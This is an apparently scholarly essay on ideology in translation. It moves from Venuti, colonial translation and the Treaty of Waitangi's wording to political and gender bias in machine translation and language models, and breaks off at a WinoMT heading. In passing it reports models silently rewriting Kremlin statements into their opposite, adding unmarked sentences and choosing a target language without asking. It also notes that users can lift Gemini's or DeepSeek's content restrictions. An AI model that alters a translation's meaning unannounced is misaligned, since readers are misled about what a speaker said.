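In *The Translator's Invisibility* (1995), Lawrence Venuti argued that publishers, reviewers and readers in Britain and the United States accept a translation when it reads so smoothly that it seems to be the original. He called this an "illusion of transparency". Translators create it by constantly reworking the foreign text, and the smoother the result, the less of that work anyone can see. Venuti called this strategy domestication, because it fits the foreign text to values its new readers already hold. The alternative, foreignization, keeps some of the foreign text's strangeness.

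Munday (2016), in *Introducing Translation Studies*, presents domestication and foreignization as ends of a continuum and as ethical attitudes to a foreign culture. Venuti tried foreignization in his own translation, mixing old-fashioned words with modern ones such as "con artist" to jar the reader. Some reviewers liked noticing the translator, and others attacked the translation for not being fluent.

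Venuti argues convincingly that fluency conceals the translator's influence. A German reader in 1950 had no reason to question the phrase "these Germans". His case that fluency signals a particular ideology is less convincing, since a translator could also write a fluent version of a radical pamphlet. His argument is also mainly about translation into English, where the market is large and powerful, and it may not apply to a missionary translating out of English.

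In her 1992 book *Siting translation*, Tejaswini Niranjana argued that scholars, administrators and missionaries in colonial India translated Indian texts in order to extend the empire. She said their translations helped to portray Indians as an exotic, unchanging people outside history, which made them easier to control. She also blamed the theory that a translation simply represents what is already there, because people who accept this theory don't ask who chose the texts or what the translator did to them. In a review titled *Translation, post-colonialism and power*, Teronen found her analysis convincing but wanted more concrete examples, the lack of which is a serious weakness in an argument about what translations did.

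Colonised people also used translation for their own ends. In *Translation in a postcolonial context*, Tymoczko (1999) studied English translations of early Irish literature made during Ireland's struggle for independence, and found that translators resisted British rule in many ways. Nationalists wanted images of Ireland that would counter English stereotypes. One of her main cases is the *Táin Bó Cúailnge*, the central work of medieval Irish heroic literature. Her evidence includes missing translations as well as existing ones, so it covers texts that a side-by-side comparison would leave out. But drawing conclusions from a missing translation is riskier, because its absence might be due to embarrassment, lack of money or the difficulty of Old Irish.

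In her work on wars and political conflicts, Mona Baker treats translators as people who retell narratives, the stories through which each side understands a conflict. Baker (2007), in *Reframing conflict in translation*, examined how translators and interpreters strengthen, weaken or alter the disputed parts of a story by framing it, or guiding how the audience will interpret it. Baker (2005), in *Narratives in and of Translation*, argued that translators also help circulate stories that fuel conflict, and she rejects the idea that translation naturally promotes peace.

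A frame can influence readers even when every sentence in it is accurate. Sepp and Humblé report that the jacket of the East German edition of Anne Frank's diary mentioned that the Red Army had freed her father from Auschwitz. This was true, but it also suited a state that based its legitimacy on having opposed the Nazis.

### "Sovereignty" and *kāwanatanga*

In the colonial case of the Treaty of Waitangi, the dispute is over a few words. William Hobson, Britain's representative in New Zealand, took an English text to the missionary Henry Williams on 4 February 1840. Williams and his 21-year-old son Edward translated it overnight, according to the national museum, Te Papa. Māori chiefs heard the translation on 5 February, and more than forty signed it the next day.

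In the English version of the first article, the chiefs ceded "all the rights and powers of Sovereignty" to the Queen. In the Māori version, they ceded *te Kawanatanga katoa*. *Te* means "the" and *katoa* means "all" or "complete". *Kawana* is the English word "governor" adapted to Māori sounds, and *-tanga* makes it an abstract noun, so the phrase means roughly "the complete government".

The English text of the second article guaranteed the chiefs "exclusive and undisturbed possession" of their lands, forests and fisheries. The Māori text guaranteed them *te tino rangatiratanga*. *Rangatira* means "chief" and *tino* strengthens the word after it. Treaty Resource Centre's *Te Tiriti o Waitangi* (2023) translates the phrase back into English as "the unqualified exercise of their chieftainship". The chiefs gave up sovereignty and kept their property in the English text, but gave up government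 and kept their chieftainship in the Māori text.

The language made part of this shift unavoidable. The Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates Māori claims against the Crown, explains in *Meaning of the treaty* that "sovereignty" had no direct equivalent in Māori society because chiefs held full authority, or *mana*, over their own areas. But Williams had other words available. When he translated a declaration of independence by northern chiefs in 1835, he used *kingitanga*, "kingship", and *mana* for "sovereign power and authority", and *kāwanatanga* for a lesser "function of government". Meredith and Higgins point out in *Ko Te Tiriti o Waitangi, i te tau 1840* that in the preamble to the 1840 treaty, *kāwanatanga* stands for both "Sovereign Authority" and "Civil Government". Anyone who read only the Māori would not know that the English distinguished between the two.

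However, according to an account in The Spinoff, the draft that Williams translated was missing, and none of the four English versions of the treaty that the historian Ruth Ross found matched the Māori text. Historians are therefore comparing his translation with texts closely related to its source.

Ross argued in 1972 that Williams mistranslated deliberately. She thought he should have used the word *mana* and that leaving it out was "no accidental oversight". Her suspicion is understandable, because a chief might well have refused to sign away his *mana*.

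Wyatt (2026), in *One Faith, One Love, One Law*, disputes this reading. Ross could not speak Māori, and she did not discuss Williams's account, in which he had "no doubt" that the chiefs understood they were surrendering the government of the country. That account can't settle the matter alone, because he gave it later, when asked whether he had misled people. Wyatt's better evidence is what the chiefs said. Te Kemara feared that under a governor he could be hanged. Another chief, Hara, explained the treaty elsewhere by drawing the Queen above the chiefs, as the chiefs were above their tribes. This suggests that some signatories expected the governor to have real power over them, although Ross distrusted the surviving records because she thought they had a missionary bias.

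Carpenter (2025), in *Reconciling the Treaty/te Tiriti Through the Discourse of Civil Government/Kāwanatanga*, offers a different defence of Williams, based on English usage. He analysed about 25,000 pages of British periodicals, books and debates, mostly from the 1830s, and found "government" some 60 times as often as "sovereignty". He argues that British people thought about political authority mainly as government, so *kāwanatanga* was a fair translation. He adds that the Māori prayer book used *kawana* for God, which makes it hard to argue that the word could only mean a minor official.

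Word counts can show which ideas came easily to a British missionary, but not that the two words meant the same thing, and whoever drafted the English treaty picked the rarer one. The counts also reveal little about the Māori audience, who knew the word *kawana* from the Bible and from the governor of New South Wales. Carpenter takes a middle position, arguing that the chiefs agreed to real government by the Crown but expected to keep most authority within their tribes.

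Ned Fletcher, another scholar of the treaty, reads the English text as closer in meaning to the Māori one. He told the magazine E-Tangata that people in 1840 could think of British sovereignty as compatible with tribal self-government, and that the idea that sovereignty is absolute and indivisible came later. Wyatt disagrees with him about how far British law was meant to reach, and thinks it applied to Māori from the start.

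In *Treaty Signatories Did Not Cede Sovereignty in February 1840* (2014), the Waitangi Tribunal announced that Britain had meant to acquire sovereignty but "did not explain this" to the chiefs, who agreed only to share power. This finding depends heavily on what Hobson and his agents said aloud, and it doesn't require Williams to have lied in the written text. His motive remains uncertain. NZHistory, the government's history site, says he may have chosen words that would win agreement because he believed Māori would be better off under the British. It also notes that he spent much of a night discussing the treaty with chiefs and then suggested no changes, which some people take to mean he did not think the Māori text seriously misleading.

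### Choice, ideology and intention

Discussions of such cases often treat three separate claims as one: that every translation involves choices, that those choices often follow an ideology, and that translators intend them to.

There is strong evidence that translators make choices. Schütz and Pressler translated largely the same Dutch into different German, and Williams translated similar ideas differently in 1835 and 1840. Translators have a great deal to decide in any text of some length and interest, though they may have little to decide in a bus timetable.

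There is also good evidence that translators' choices can follow an ideology. The shifts in Schütz's translation mostly make the crime seem less German and the victims less specifically Jewish, a pattern that random carelessness would not produce. But these studies can't show how often this happens, because scholars pick texts where ideology is likely to matter, such as Anne Frank's diary or a colonial treaty. Nobody has drawn a random sample of translations and counted how many show an ideological slant.

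Showing that a translator intended a slant takes evidence from outside the text. Such evidence exists for "these Germans", because both people responsible defended the change. For *kāwanatanga*, the evidence is a later denial and some suggestive word choices, and historians who know the documents well still disagree. Lefevere includes the intention to adapt in his definition of a refraction, which makes the question look easier than it is. A translator can also pass on a slant without meaning to. Sepp and Humblé infer from some odd renderings that Ilse Losa's 1958 Portuguese translation relied on Schütz's German, and they think Losa probably didn't know what Schütz had changed. With software, any intention would have to belong to the people who built it, and showing that takes a different kind of evidence.

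### Can a translation simply be wrong?

The traditional standard for a translation is equivalence, the idea that it should match the source in meaning, effect or some other respect. Faithfulness is the translator's duty to achieve that match. Lefevere wanted to treat both as strategies that translators adopt under particular pressures, rather than as absolute requirements. He considered "better" "an empty word" when applied to translations.

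Accuracy still constrains translators, and some renderings are wrong under any patron, such as "drops" for "liquorice" or "milli" for μ in a medicine leaflet. Lefevere partly accepts this, saying that translators make mistakes "only on the linguistic level" and that the rest is strategy. *Why waste our time on rewrites* (Lefevere, 1985) also lists language itself and the authority of the original, alongside patronage, among the constraints on a translator.

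His distinction between mistakes and strategy doesn't fit "these Germans" well. Schütz understood the Dutch, so she made no linguistic mistake, but the word "these" isn't in the Dutch text. A rendering can be both strategic and inaccurate. The comparative method depends on this, because scholars can't identify a shift unless they think some versions are closer to the source than others.

Dawson's *Waitangi, Translation, and Metaphor* offers a better reply for words like "sovereignty". It argues that people who judge Williams a failure assume translation transfers fixed meanings from one language to another. If Māori had no institution that matched British sovereignty, no Māori word could have translated it perfectly. Williams could still have done better by using two words where the English had two ideas, or by explaining the difference aloud.

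People can also disagree about what a translation should be faithful to. Otto Frank defended "these" as closer to what his daughter meant, while Schroth wanted the translation to match what she wrote. This matters when someone has to choose a standard for translations. If engineers used Schütz's German as the reference translation, a system that translated Anne's sentence exactly would lose points for omitting "these", which was not in her sentence.

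### What happened to the readers

Comparing texts shows what information a translation gave readers, but not what they learned from it. Ruth Vogel-Klein, whom Sepp and Humblé quote, attributes the success of Anne Frank's diary in Germany partly to changes in Schütz's translation that spared German readers unpleasant facts. That may be right, but Germans had no blunter version to buy in 1950, so it's impossible to tell from the sales how much was due to these changes and how much to the diary's appeal.

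The poet W. B. Yeats wondered whether his words had sent men out to be shot in Ireland's 1916 rebellion. Cronin (2001), reviewing *Translation in a postcolonial context*, asks the same about the translations by Yeats's friends Douglas Hyde and Lady Gregory, and thinks the answer might well be yes. That is possible, but the text of a translation can't establish it without diaries, letters or testimony from the people who fought.

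Many of the people who mattered most at Waitangi heard the treaty read and explained aloud. NZHistory suggests that the discussion and Williams's spoken explanation may have mattered more at the time than the differences between the written texts. It is also hard to attribute the treaty's consequences to a single word. *Tribunal Crown governance denied Te Raki Māori authority guaranteed by Te Tiriti* (Te Ao Māori News, December 2025) covers the Tribunal's findings on how the Crown governed the north for generations after 1840. Settlers might have taken much of the land even if Williams had written *mana*.

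## Tracing how developers' choices and training text enter a translation system

Historians who suspect Henry Williams of slanting his translation of the Treaty of Waitangi can search his letters for a motive. A translation system has no motives, so anyone who claims it carries its programmers' political views has to explain how those views got in. That claim can mean any of three things.

People who call a translation system biased may mean that its developers put views in on purpose, for example by training it to avoid certain statements. They may mean that the system picked up views from human translations, because it learns from millions of them and engineers score its output against others. Or they may mean that a system with no particular slant starts to favour one side when somebody uses it in a setting its developers didn't plan for.

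The second version has the best support. In *Translation and Ideology in the Age of AI*, Sharkey (2025) draws a similar distinction between the "mass ideology" of the training text and the "elite ideology" that owners and developers impose afterwards. Developers of language models do impose restrictions that sometimes affect translations. But there is little evidence that programmers write their own party politics into translation software, and doing so would be awkward. In a neural system, the name given to a disputed island usually comes from a huge set of numbers adjusted during training, not from a specific line of code.

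### Pre-existing, technical and emergent bias

Friedman and Nissenbaum sorted biases into three categories by where they come from. In 2021, Savoldi and colleagues applied these categories to gender in machine translation.

Pre-existing bias comes from institutions, practices and attitudes that existed before the system. For example, women spoke only 30% of the sentences in Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings that researchers have long used to train MT, largely because fewer women held seats. Technical bias comes from constraints and decisions in building the system. For instance, beam search favors frequent words. Network design also contributes, as multilingual systems that share components across languages retain less information about gender than systems with separate components for each language.

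Emergent bias arises once people use a system. For years Google translated the word "professor" on its own into Italian as the masculine *professore*. The output stayed the same as users' expectations changed, until Google began to offer the feminine form as well.

These categories don't match the three versions of the claim one to one. Friedman and Nissenbaum's pre-existing bias covers the first two, since it includes views that designers build in knowingly and attitudes that enter unnoticed. The third version is emergent bias. Technical bias may not reflect anyone's view, since a search method can exaggerate a pattern in the text that no one on the team knows about. Savoldi and colleagues treat the categories as points on a continuum, which seems right because most real cases fit more than one.

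### Which languages, and whose words

The first decision in building a translation system is which languages to include. *Machine Translation Shifts Power* (Paullada, 2021) traces the early American choices to the Cold War. In 1949 the scientist Warren Weaver sent a small group of linguists and engineers a memo, *Translation*, urging them to use computers to translate. Military and other federal agencies paid for much of the research that followed. They wanted to keep up with Soviet science, so Russian came first. Anthony Oettinger, then a Harvard undergraduate, recalled that a computer scientist who had received the memo recruited him because he was studying Russian.

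Funding shrank in the 1960s after an official report criticised the quality of the output, but the government remained a customer. In 1991 the Drug Enforcement Administration was funding work on Spanish and English, and later in the decade the FBI, the Navy and the intelligence agencies backed work on Chinese and Korean. These funding decisions involved value judgements about whose writing is worth reading and who should be able to read it.

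Paullada argues that this history shaped the goals of machine translation (MT) as a whole, and sees the vetting of travellers with Google Translate as a continuation of it. That seems right for the vetting, but the history explains less about MT in general, because the same technology soon had other uses. AltaVista launched the first free web translator in 1997. It descended from a Cold War programme at Georgetown University, and some people used it to write to relatives with whom they shared no language. Google's founder Sergey Brin said that the company took up translation after licensed software turned a Korean fan's message into nonsense about "sliced raw fish shoes". Today developers mostly leave out languages with too little digital text or too small a market, which is also a judgement about whom to serve, though not a military one.

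Developers next choose what text the system will learn from. Parallel text exists mainly where an institution has paid for translation, so a system trained on it learns how parliaments, companies and religious publishers write. An engineer who uses Europarl judges its writing good enough to imitate, but needn't agree with any politician in it. Paullada points out that translations which engineers treat as a gold standard contain the positions of the people who wrote them.

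### One sentence in, one answer out

In a 1947 letter, Weaver wrote that when he looked at a Russian article, he told himself it was "really written in English" but coded in strange symbols, which he would now decode. The idea came from wartime codebreaking and persisted in statistical translation, where the formula given earlier treats the source as a garbled version of some target sentence and is used to recover that sentence.

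Weaver's comparison of translation to codebreaking implies that each text has one right translation. This is nearly true of chemistry papers, the kind of text the agencies wanted translated, though Weaver conceded that poetry was different. It is not true of the Finnish pronoun *hän*, which can mean either "he" or "she". A human translator can ask the client or add a note, but software that takes one sentence and returns one answer has to guess. Whoever defined the task that way decided that a guess is better than a question, which is often right, since few people would use a translator that asked about every pronoun.

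In *We're Cooked!*, Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026) tested whether language models ask for clarification when a translation request doesn't name the target language. They gave eight models an English recipe and asked for a translation in one of 17 languages, identifying the target language only by a word such as "aggressor", "enemy", "coloniser" or, as a control, "neighbour". The models rarely refused. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked for clarification more than the others, but most models usually picked a language without asking. All eight translated the recipe into Russian for some requests written in Ukrainian, Georgian, Armenian and Azerbaijani, and into Arabic for some written in Hebrew.

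This is good evidence that a model will make a political choice the user left open without telling the user, but poor evidence of developers' politics. Russian was the most common choice after English for almost every model and every word, and the Chinese models did not default to Chinese, nor the French one to French. The request is also political because it mentions an enemy, even though the recipe is not. The 15,680 responses amount to fewer separate observations, because each of 1,568 combinations ran ten times at a setting that removes most randomness. The experiment also tested which language the models chose, while most complaints about political translation concern wording.

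### Tuning and refusals

Developers' deliberate choices are easiest to find in tuning, when they decide which requests a language model should decline. Those decisions can affect translation even if the developers weren't thinking about translation.

*Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation*, a 2025 study, reports that language models often refuse to translate harmful or biased text that Google's conventional service will translate. The team needed such text to teach another model what to refuse, so they sent those examples, about 5% of their data, to a conventional system. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) describes the same obstacle in software that translates posts into English to check them for abuse. If the model refuses to translate an abusive post, the software cannot check it. Further training on translation lowered the refusal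 rate, so refusals depend on the developers' choices and are not inevitable.

The restrictions can also have effects that no policy would prescribe. *MultiSlav* (2025) tested GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2, both now old, on a standard set of sentences and got 109 and 23 empty responses respectively (0.55% and 0.12%). One system translated "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" into Polish but blocked the Czech translation. The developer filtered content deliberately but probably didn't intend to treat the two languages differently.

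China offers the clearest case of developers deliberately putting political views into a model, because the government requires them to. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that Chinese law requires content restrictions on topics such as Taiwan's sovereignty, which companies apply both in training and through filters around the finished model. The programmers' own opinions may have nothing to do with it. However, researchers have mostly documented models declining or evading questions, and a model that won't discuss Tiananmen Square might still translate a newspaper article about it.

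Users can remove some of these restrictions. *LLMs for Translation* (2025), a study of historical texts, notes that people who use Google's Gemini through its programming interface can change its safety settings, and that people who run their own copy of DeepSeek can avoid the layer that blocks questions about Tiananmen. A historian with some technical skill can therefore get a translation that an ordinary user of the app may not get.

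### Scores and screens

Engineers then test whether a change has improved the system, usually by scoring its output against a reference translation. As Savoldi and colleagues point out, these scores treat all errors alike. Swapping "militant" for "terrorist" in a twenty-word sentence lowers the score about as much as swapping "large" for "big". If the test set has the same imbalance as the training text, a biased guess can even raise the score. Developers who rely on these scores are assuming that the reference is right and that every departure from it matters equally.

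Benchmark developers also choose the test sentences. *Benchmarking Machine Translation on Chinese Social Media Texts* (2026) used a prompt to have a model flag violent, pornographic or "politically sensitive" posts, with instructions to be strict and flag anything suspicious. There are decent reasons to keep such posts out of a public dataset, but a benchmark without them can't show how systems translate politically sensitive text.

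Developers' last choice is what to show on the screen. A single translation hides the system's guess about gender, which Google reveals by showing both a "he" and a "she" version. A note saying that the source doesn't specify gender would be more honest still, but it would add clutter. Developers who show only one answer have judged that most users would rather not know how much the system guessed.

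### Was "Diaoyu" a mistake?

NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, started a subtitle service for its live international television in 2020. The service made English captions from the audio, and Google's software translated them. On 10 February 2025, during a report on China's reaction to a summit between Japan and the United States, an employee noticed that some of the Chinese subtitles used the Chinese name for the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. The Japan News' *Senkaku Islands Referred to as Diaoyu Islands in Subtitles of NHK Report* (2025) gives two examples, "Diaoyu Islands in Okinawa Prefecture" and "Japan controls the Diaoyu Islands".

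NHK shut down the whole service that day. The Japan News counted nine languages, while Jiji Press' *NHK ends AI-based multilingual subtitle service* (2025) counted ten. The counts may differ because the languages listed in the Asia-Pacific Broadcasting Union's *NHK WORLD-JAPAN introduces Ukrainian subtitles* (2022) total nine if simplified and traditional Chinese count as one, and ten if they don't. NHK's president, Nobuo Inaba, blamed "unstable translations" and said the broadcaster urgently needed its own system.

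The subtitles identified the right islands by the name Chinese speakers normally use, Diaoyu. By that standard they were correct, just as "Germany" is a correct translation of *Deutschland*. They would be odd as propaganda, because one puts the islands in a Japanese prefecture and the other says that Japan controls them. The second version of the claim is the most likely explanation. Chinese text mostly uses the name Diaoyu, so a system trained on it could have learned to do the same without anyone intending it.

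NHK's objection still makes sense. The English captions said "Senkaku", Chinese has a written form of that name, and using one name or the other signals a position in the dispute. A viewer who saw "Diaoyu" under an NHK broadcast could reasonably take it for NHK's own usage. The subtitle was therefore normal Chinese but breached NHK's editorial line. It is a good example of emergent bias, because a general-purpose translator can follow its readers' habits without much trouble until a public broadcaster with an official position uses it on air. A list of required names would probably have prevented the problem.

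People who record AI failures have treated the case as simpler than this. The AI Incident Database's *NHK Terminates AI Translation Service After Geopolitical Naming Error* calls it a "naming error" and lists NHK, the Japanese government, viewers, public trust in the media and Japan-China relations as allegedly harmed. An AI-generated explanation in OECD's *NHK Halts AI-Driven Multilingual Subtitles Over Translation Error* calls it a malfunction and a "realized harm". Both labels depend on accepting NHK's standard for the right name. Thai and Ukrainian viewers, among others, suffered the more tangible loss, because they lost their subtitles over a word in the Chinese ones.

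In an earlier incident at NHK, in August 2024, a Chinese-language radio announcer departed from the script and said on air that the islands were Chinese territory. This was a deliberate political statement by someone who knew what the script said and could be asked about it afterwards. The subtitles contained no claim about who owned the islands, except perhaps that Japan did.

Koreans raised related complaints in 2026 over Dokdo and kimchi. Dokdo is the Korean name for islets that South Korea controls and Japan claims as Takeshima, so a system that writes "Takeshima" for Japanese readers raises the same question as "Diaoyu". Chinese speakers have commonly called kimchi *pao cai*, which is also the name of a Chinese dish of pickled vegetables. In 2021, South Korea's culture ministry adopted a new Chinese word, *xinqi*, to distinguish the two. The kimchi complaint is about accuracy as well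 as national pride, because the common translation can make readers think of the wrong food. A system trained on older text will keep using *pao cai* for some time.

### How language models translate political text

A few recent studies have examined whether language models change political wording in translation. In *Comparative Analysis of Ideological Moderation and Bias in LLM Translation*, Levit, Zhitomirsky-Geffet and Pshititsky (2026) had three models translate controversial texts between Hebrew and English. The texts contained terms such as "terrorist", "militant" and "Judea and Samaria", the Israeli government's name for the West Bank. ChatGPT-4 moderated the text to the left when translating into English and shifted it to the right when translating into Hebrew. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 kept closer to the source.

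ChatGPT's shift reverses with the direction of translation, so it looks more like the model is fitting the text to what people usually write in the target language, as with Diaoyu. A single political line from its developers should have pushed both translations the same way. Venuti called this kind of fitting domestication, and human translators do it all the time. The difference between the models suggests that it isn't inevitable, but doesn't show whether training text or tuning explains it. The literal version may not always be the neutral one, since "Judea and Samaria" may sound ordinary to many Hebrew readers and provocative to English ones.

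The GDELT Project, which monitors news around the world, reports much cruder changes. It has seen language models rewrite Kremlin statements to praise the Ukrainian government and condemn Putin, and make a speech attacking a president sound neutral or even favourable. The models also add explanatory sentences without marking them as additions. These are clear mistranslations, and much worse than a disputed name, because a reader would come away with the opposite of what the speaker said. GDELT attributes some of the rewriting to tuning and safety restrictions, which is plausible. These examples don't show how common such rewriting is, and models change quickly.

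The GDELT Project's *Discrimination, Bias & Western Utopia In LLM-Based Machine Translation* contrasts language models with older systems, which it describes as translating everything neutrally. The older systems did translate nearly everything, including news that language models now refuse, but they were not neutral. For example, they translated Finnish sentences about nurses using "she", although Finnish pronouns don't mark gender.

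Sharkey looked for political slant in DeepL, an ordinary translation system, by giving it German sentences about the left and the right with matching structure. Where the German used *setzen sich für* ("work for" or "support") for both American parties, DeepL wrote that the Democrats were "in favour of social change" and that the Republicans "advocate social stability". Sharkey reads this as a bias to the left, because "advocate" draws attention to right-wing effort and makes left-wing positions seem natural. One verb is weak evidence for that, and another reader could find "advocate" more respectful than "in favour of". Changing a political keyword while keeping the grammar the same is a sound method, but showing a leaning would take hundreds of pairs and judges who didn't know which party was which.

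In the largest study, *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, Lerner and Yvon (2025) tested whether models translate some political groups better than others. They took 23,386 sentences from European Parliament debates of 2011, each available in 21 languages, and had five open models translate them in all 420 directions. Because quality scores aren't comparable between language pairs, they ranked the eight political groups within each pair, giving the worst-translated group 0 points and the best 7. If a model treated all groups alike, each would average 3.5 points.

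On COMET, a quality score produced by a trained neural model, the centre-right averaged between 5.8 and 6.7 points depending on the translation model, the centre-left between 5.2 and 5.8, and the radical left between 0.3 and 0.9. Members outside any group, many of them from the far right, also scored low. The Greens did too, though not on BLEU. The models therefore favoured large mainstream parties over outsiders, but scores did not rise or fall steadily from left to right.

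Rankings don't show how large the gaps are. When the biggest model translated into English, the centre-left's BLEU score was 41.6 and the radical left's 39.8, a difference that few readers would notice in a single speech. No human judges checked the translations. Parties also talk about different subjects, although Lerner and Yvon found that party had an effect independent of topic. Most importantly, a lower score is a quality-of-service gap and doesn't show that the translation moved the speaker's opinion towards the centre, since any loss of meaning behind it could go in any direction.

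In a follow-up, Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Sur l'équité politique des grands modèles de langue multilingues*, tried to find the stage of training at which the gap arises. They used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text:

PPL = 2^(−(1/L) × Σ log₂ P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

Here L is the number of words or word pieces in the text, and each P is the probability the model gave to the next one. A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words. They measured perplexity on the human translations of each group's speeches, giving the models the source sentence, before and after the models were tuned.

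Groups whose speeches were harder to predict tended to get worse translations. Before the models were tuned, the correlations ranged from −0.57 to −0.95, and the ranking of the groups hardly changed after tuning. Lerner and Yvon conclude that the bias comes from the initial training on large amounts of text and that tuning changes it little. This supports the second version of the claim over the first.

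The support is moderate, because each correlation rests on only eight groups and there are exceptions. For example, when the largest model was given the speeches without their sources, the radical left's were more predictable than the liberals', yet the model translated the radical left far worse. Perplexity averaged over thousands of sentences would also miss the kind of tuning that people worry about most. Training a model to soften "terrorist" in a few dozen places would barely change the average.

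There is still little research on how developers' choices and training text enter translation systems. In *ETHICA-MT*, Asscher, Ahmad and colleagues built a framework and a dataset for testing which ethical approach a model follows by default when a translation involves conflicting demands. They say nobody had examined these defaults systematically.

### Opinions are weaker evidence

Many more studies ask language models for their opinions in different languages. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave five models the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements, in English, Spanish and French. For four or five of the ten pairs of models, switching from English to Spanish or French reversed which model was further left or more libertarian. Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Beyond Borders*,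 also found that answers to the same statements varied across 33 languages. Other researchers found very few differences among five Western European languages. Levy Yeyati and colleagues report that the size and sometimes the direction of a shift depend on how the questions are worded.

Even a solid result of this kind would be weak evidence about how a model translates, because agreeing with a statement and translating it are different tasks. A model that rejects a slogan in every language might still translate it perfectly. The two are easy to mix up. Gorovaia and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Smirnov as evidence that translations of a civil-society document differ between Russian and Ukrainian, but the title of Smirnov's paper describes the task as "analysis" of contested documents.

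The questionnaires also have to be translated. Nadeem and colleagues say that people translated the statements in their 50-country benchmark, while Levy Yeyati and colleagues say that software did. If software did, some of the apparent change in a model's opinions could come from the translation software.

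## Controlled tests of gender in machine translation

Gender is easier to test than politics because readers can easily agree on whether a system wrote "he" or "she", while they may disagree about whether "advocate" flatters the Republicans. Researchers can give a system hundreds of sentences that are identical except for one word and count how often it uses each pronoun.

Some tests use sentences that don't reveal anyone's gender. No single translation is wrong, so researchers look for a pattern across many of them. Other tests use sentences that do reveal gender, so each translation is either right or wrong.

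### Neutral pronouns and job titles

The simplest test is a template with a gap for a job title. In *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018) took 1,019 jobs from US labour statistics and put them into sentences meaning "he/she is an engineer" in 12 languages, using gender-neutral pronouns. Google Translate used "he" in 59% of the English translations, "she" in 12% and a neutral pronoun in 16%. The researchers couldn't find a pronoun in the rest.

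They assumed that a translation tool may reflect the inequality in society but should not exaggerate it, so they didn't expect an even split between "he" and "she". Google Translate failed even this lenient standard. Women's share of these jobs averaged 36%, but "she" made up only about 17% of the translations that used "he" or "she".

Results varied widely around the average between languages. From Malay, 88% of the translations had "he" and 4% had "she", while from Finnish the figures were 57% and 34%. The templates also had flaws. One of the paper's examples is the Hungarian *ő egy ápolónő*, which Google translated as "she's a nurse". "She" was correct, because *nő* means "woman" and *ápolónő* is a female nurse. A few such sentences can't explain a gap between 59% and 12%, but they show how hard it is to write neutral sentences in a dozen languages.

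Results also depend on what the translations are compared with. In *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Farkas and Németh (2020) used Google Translate to translate Hungarian sentences about jobs into English. They compared the genders in the translations with the gender makeup of the workforce in both the source and target countries, and with a survey of which jobs Hungarians consider masculine or feminine. They found bias against both genders, though much more often against women.

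The same pattern appeared in early versions of ChatGPT. In *ChatGPT Perpetuates Gender Bias in Machine Translation and Ignores Non-Gendered Pronouns*, Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) asked it to translate Bengali sentences about 50 jobs on ten days. It always used "he" for 29 jobs, including doctor and engineer, and always used "she" for 11, including nurse and hairdresser. For six others, it wrote "he/she", and for the remaining four, its choice varied during the first few days. In one run each for Farsi, Malay, Tagalog, Thai and Turkish, it used "he" for 35 to 39 of the 50 jobs. It never used "they".

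Ghosh and Caliskan then added a morning routine to the Bengali sentences. If the person cooked breakfast, cleaned or read a book before work, ChatGPT wrote "she" for every job, including doctor. A test of job titles alone would have missed this. It would also have missed the assumption about couples that Savoldi and colleagues exposed with their August 2024 sentences about a girl's and a boy's "partner".

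When translating from English into Bengali, ChatGPT used the more respectful pronoun *tini* for men but a plainer pronoun for women in the same job. English pronouns don't mark this difference in respect. The first author, who speaks Bengali, noticed the pattern. An automatic test that checked only for masculine and feminine nouns could have missed it, because ChatGPT got all of those nouns right.

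### Comparing translations with the workforce

One-line templates are unlike most of what people translate. Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025), in *Assumed Identities*, used a language model to write 9,805 short English texts, including news reports, stories and conversations. Each text mentioned a job without giving the person's gender, and together the texts covered all 436 occupations in an international classification. Six translation systems translated them into French and Greek.

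To score the results, they compared the share of translations with a given gender, p, with an expected share, r:

GRAPE = (p − r) / r

A score of 0 means the system used a gender as often as expected, and a score of 1 means it used that gender twice as often as expected. The expected share can be 50% or the gender's real share of workers in the job.

The scores, measured against an even split, imply that the systems chose masculine forms between 79% and nearly 99% of the time. Google Translate into Greek was the most extreme. On average, the systems gave 293 of the 436 occupations the same gender in every text, regardless of the story, which is what happens when a system always picks the more likely word.

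The systems' choices of gender don't closely match the workforce. In France, women hold more than 90% of the jobs in one secretarial category, but most systems used the masculine for them over 80% of the time. In French, Google Translate used the masculine for about 98% of jobs that people see as masculine or neutral and 55% of those they see as feminine, so it rarely departed from the masculine unless a job had a feminine stereotype. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues found that the outputs matched stereotypes slightly better than employment data, although the stereotype ratings they used dated from 1975.

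*Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* tested 15 systems on 1,827 Basque sentences, including Google Translate and newer models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. All of the systems favoured masculine forms in Spanish and French. The researchers also checked whether jobs with more women in the Basque workforce had more feminine translations. For Spanish, the correlation was 0.49 for GPT-5, 0.39 for Google Translate and 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

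A higher correlation doesn't mean a more balanced system. If a model translated 5% of engineers and 10% of nurses as women, it would rank the two jobs correctly but still translate almost everyone as a man.

Housekeepers had the highest masculine GRAPE score in Spanish, 23.4, although 96.5% of them in the Basque data are women. The feminine score for nurses was only 0.18, which the Basque study describes as very weak, but the formula limits how high that score can go. If 85% of the people in a job are women, a system that always uses feminine forms gets a feminine score of 0.18, while one that always uses masculine forms gets a masculine score of 5.7. Comparing the two scores directly therefore exaggerates the difference between overusing the masculine and overusing the feminine. The Spanish masculine score for cashiers, 6.9, is slightly above the formula's maximum for a job that is 86.8%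 women, so at least one of the published figures must be wrong.

### WinoMT: sentences with a right answer

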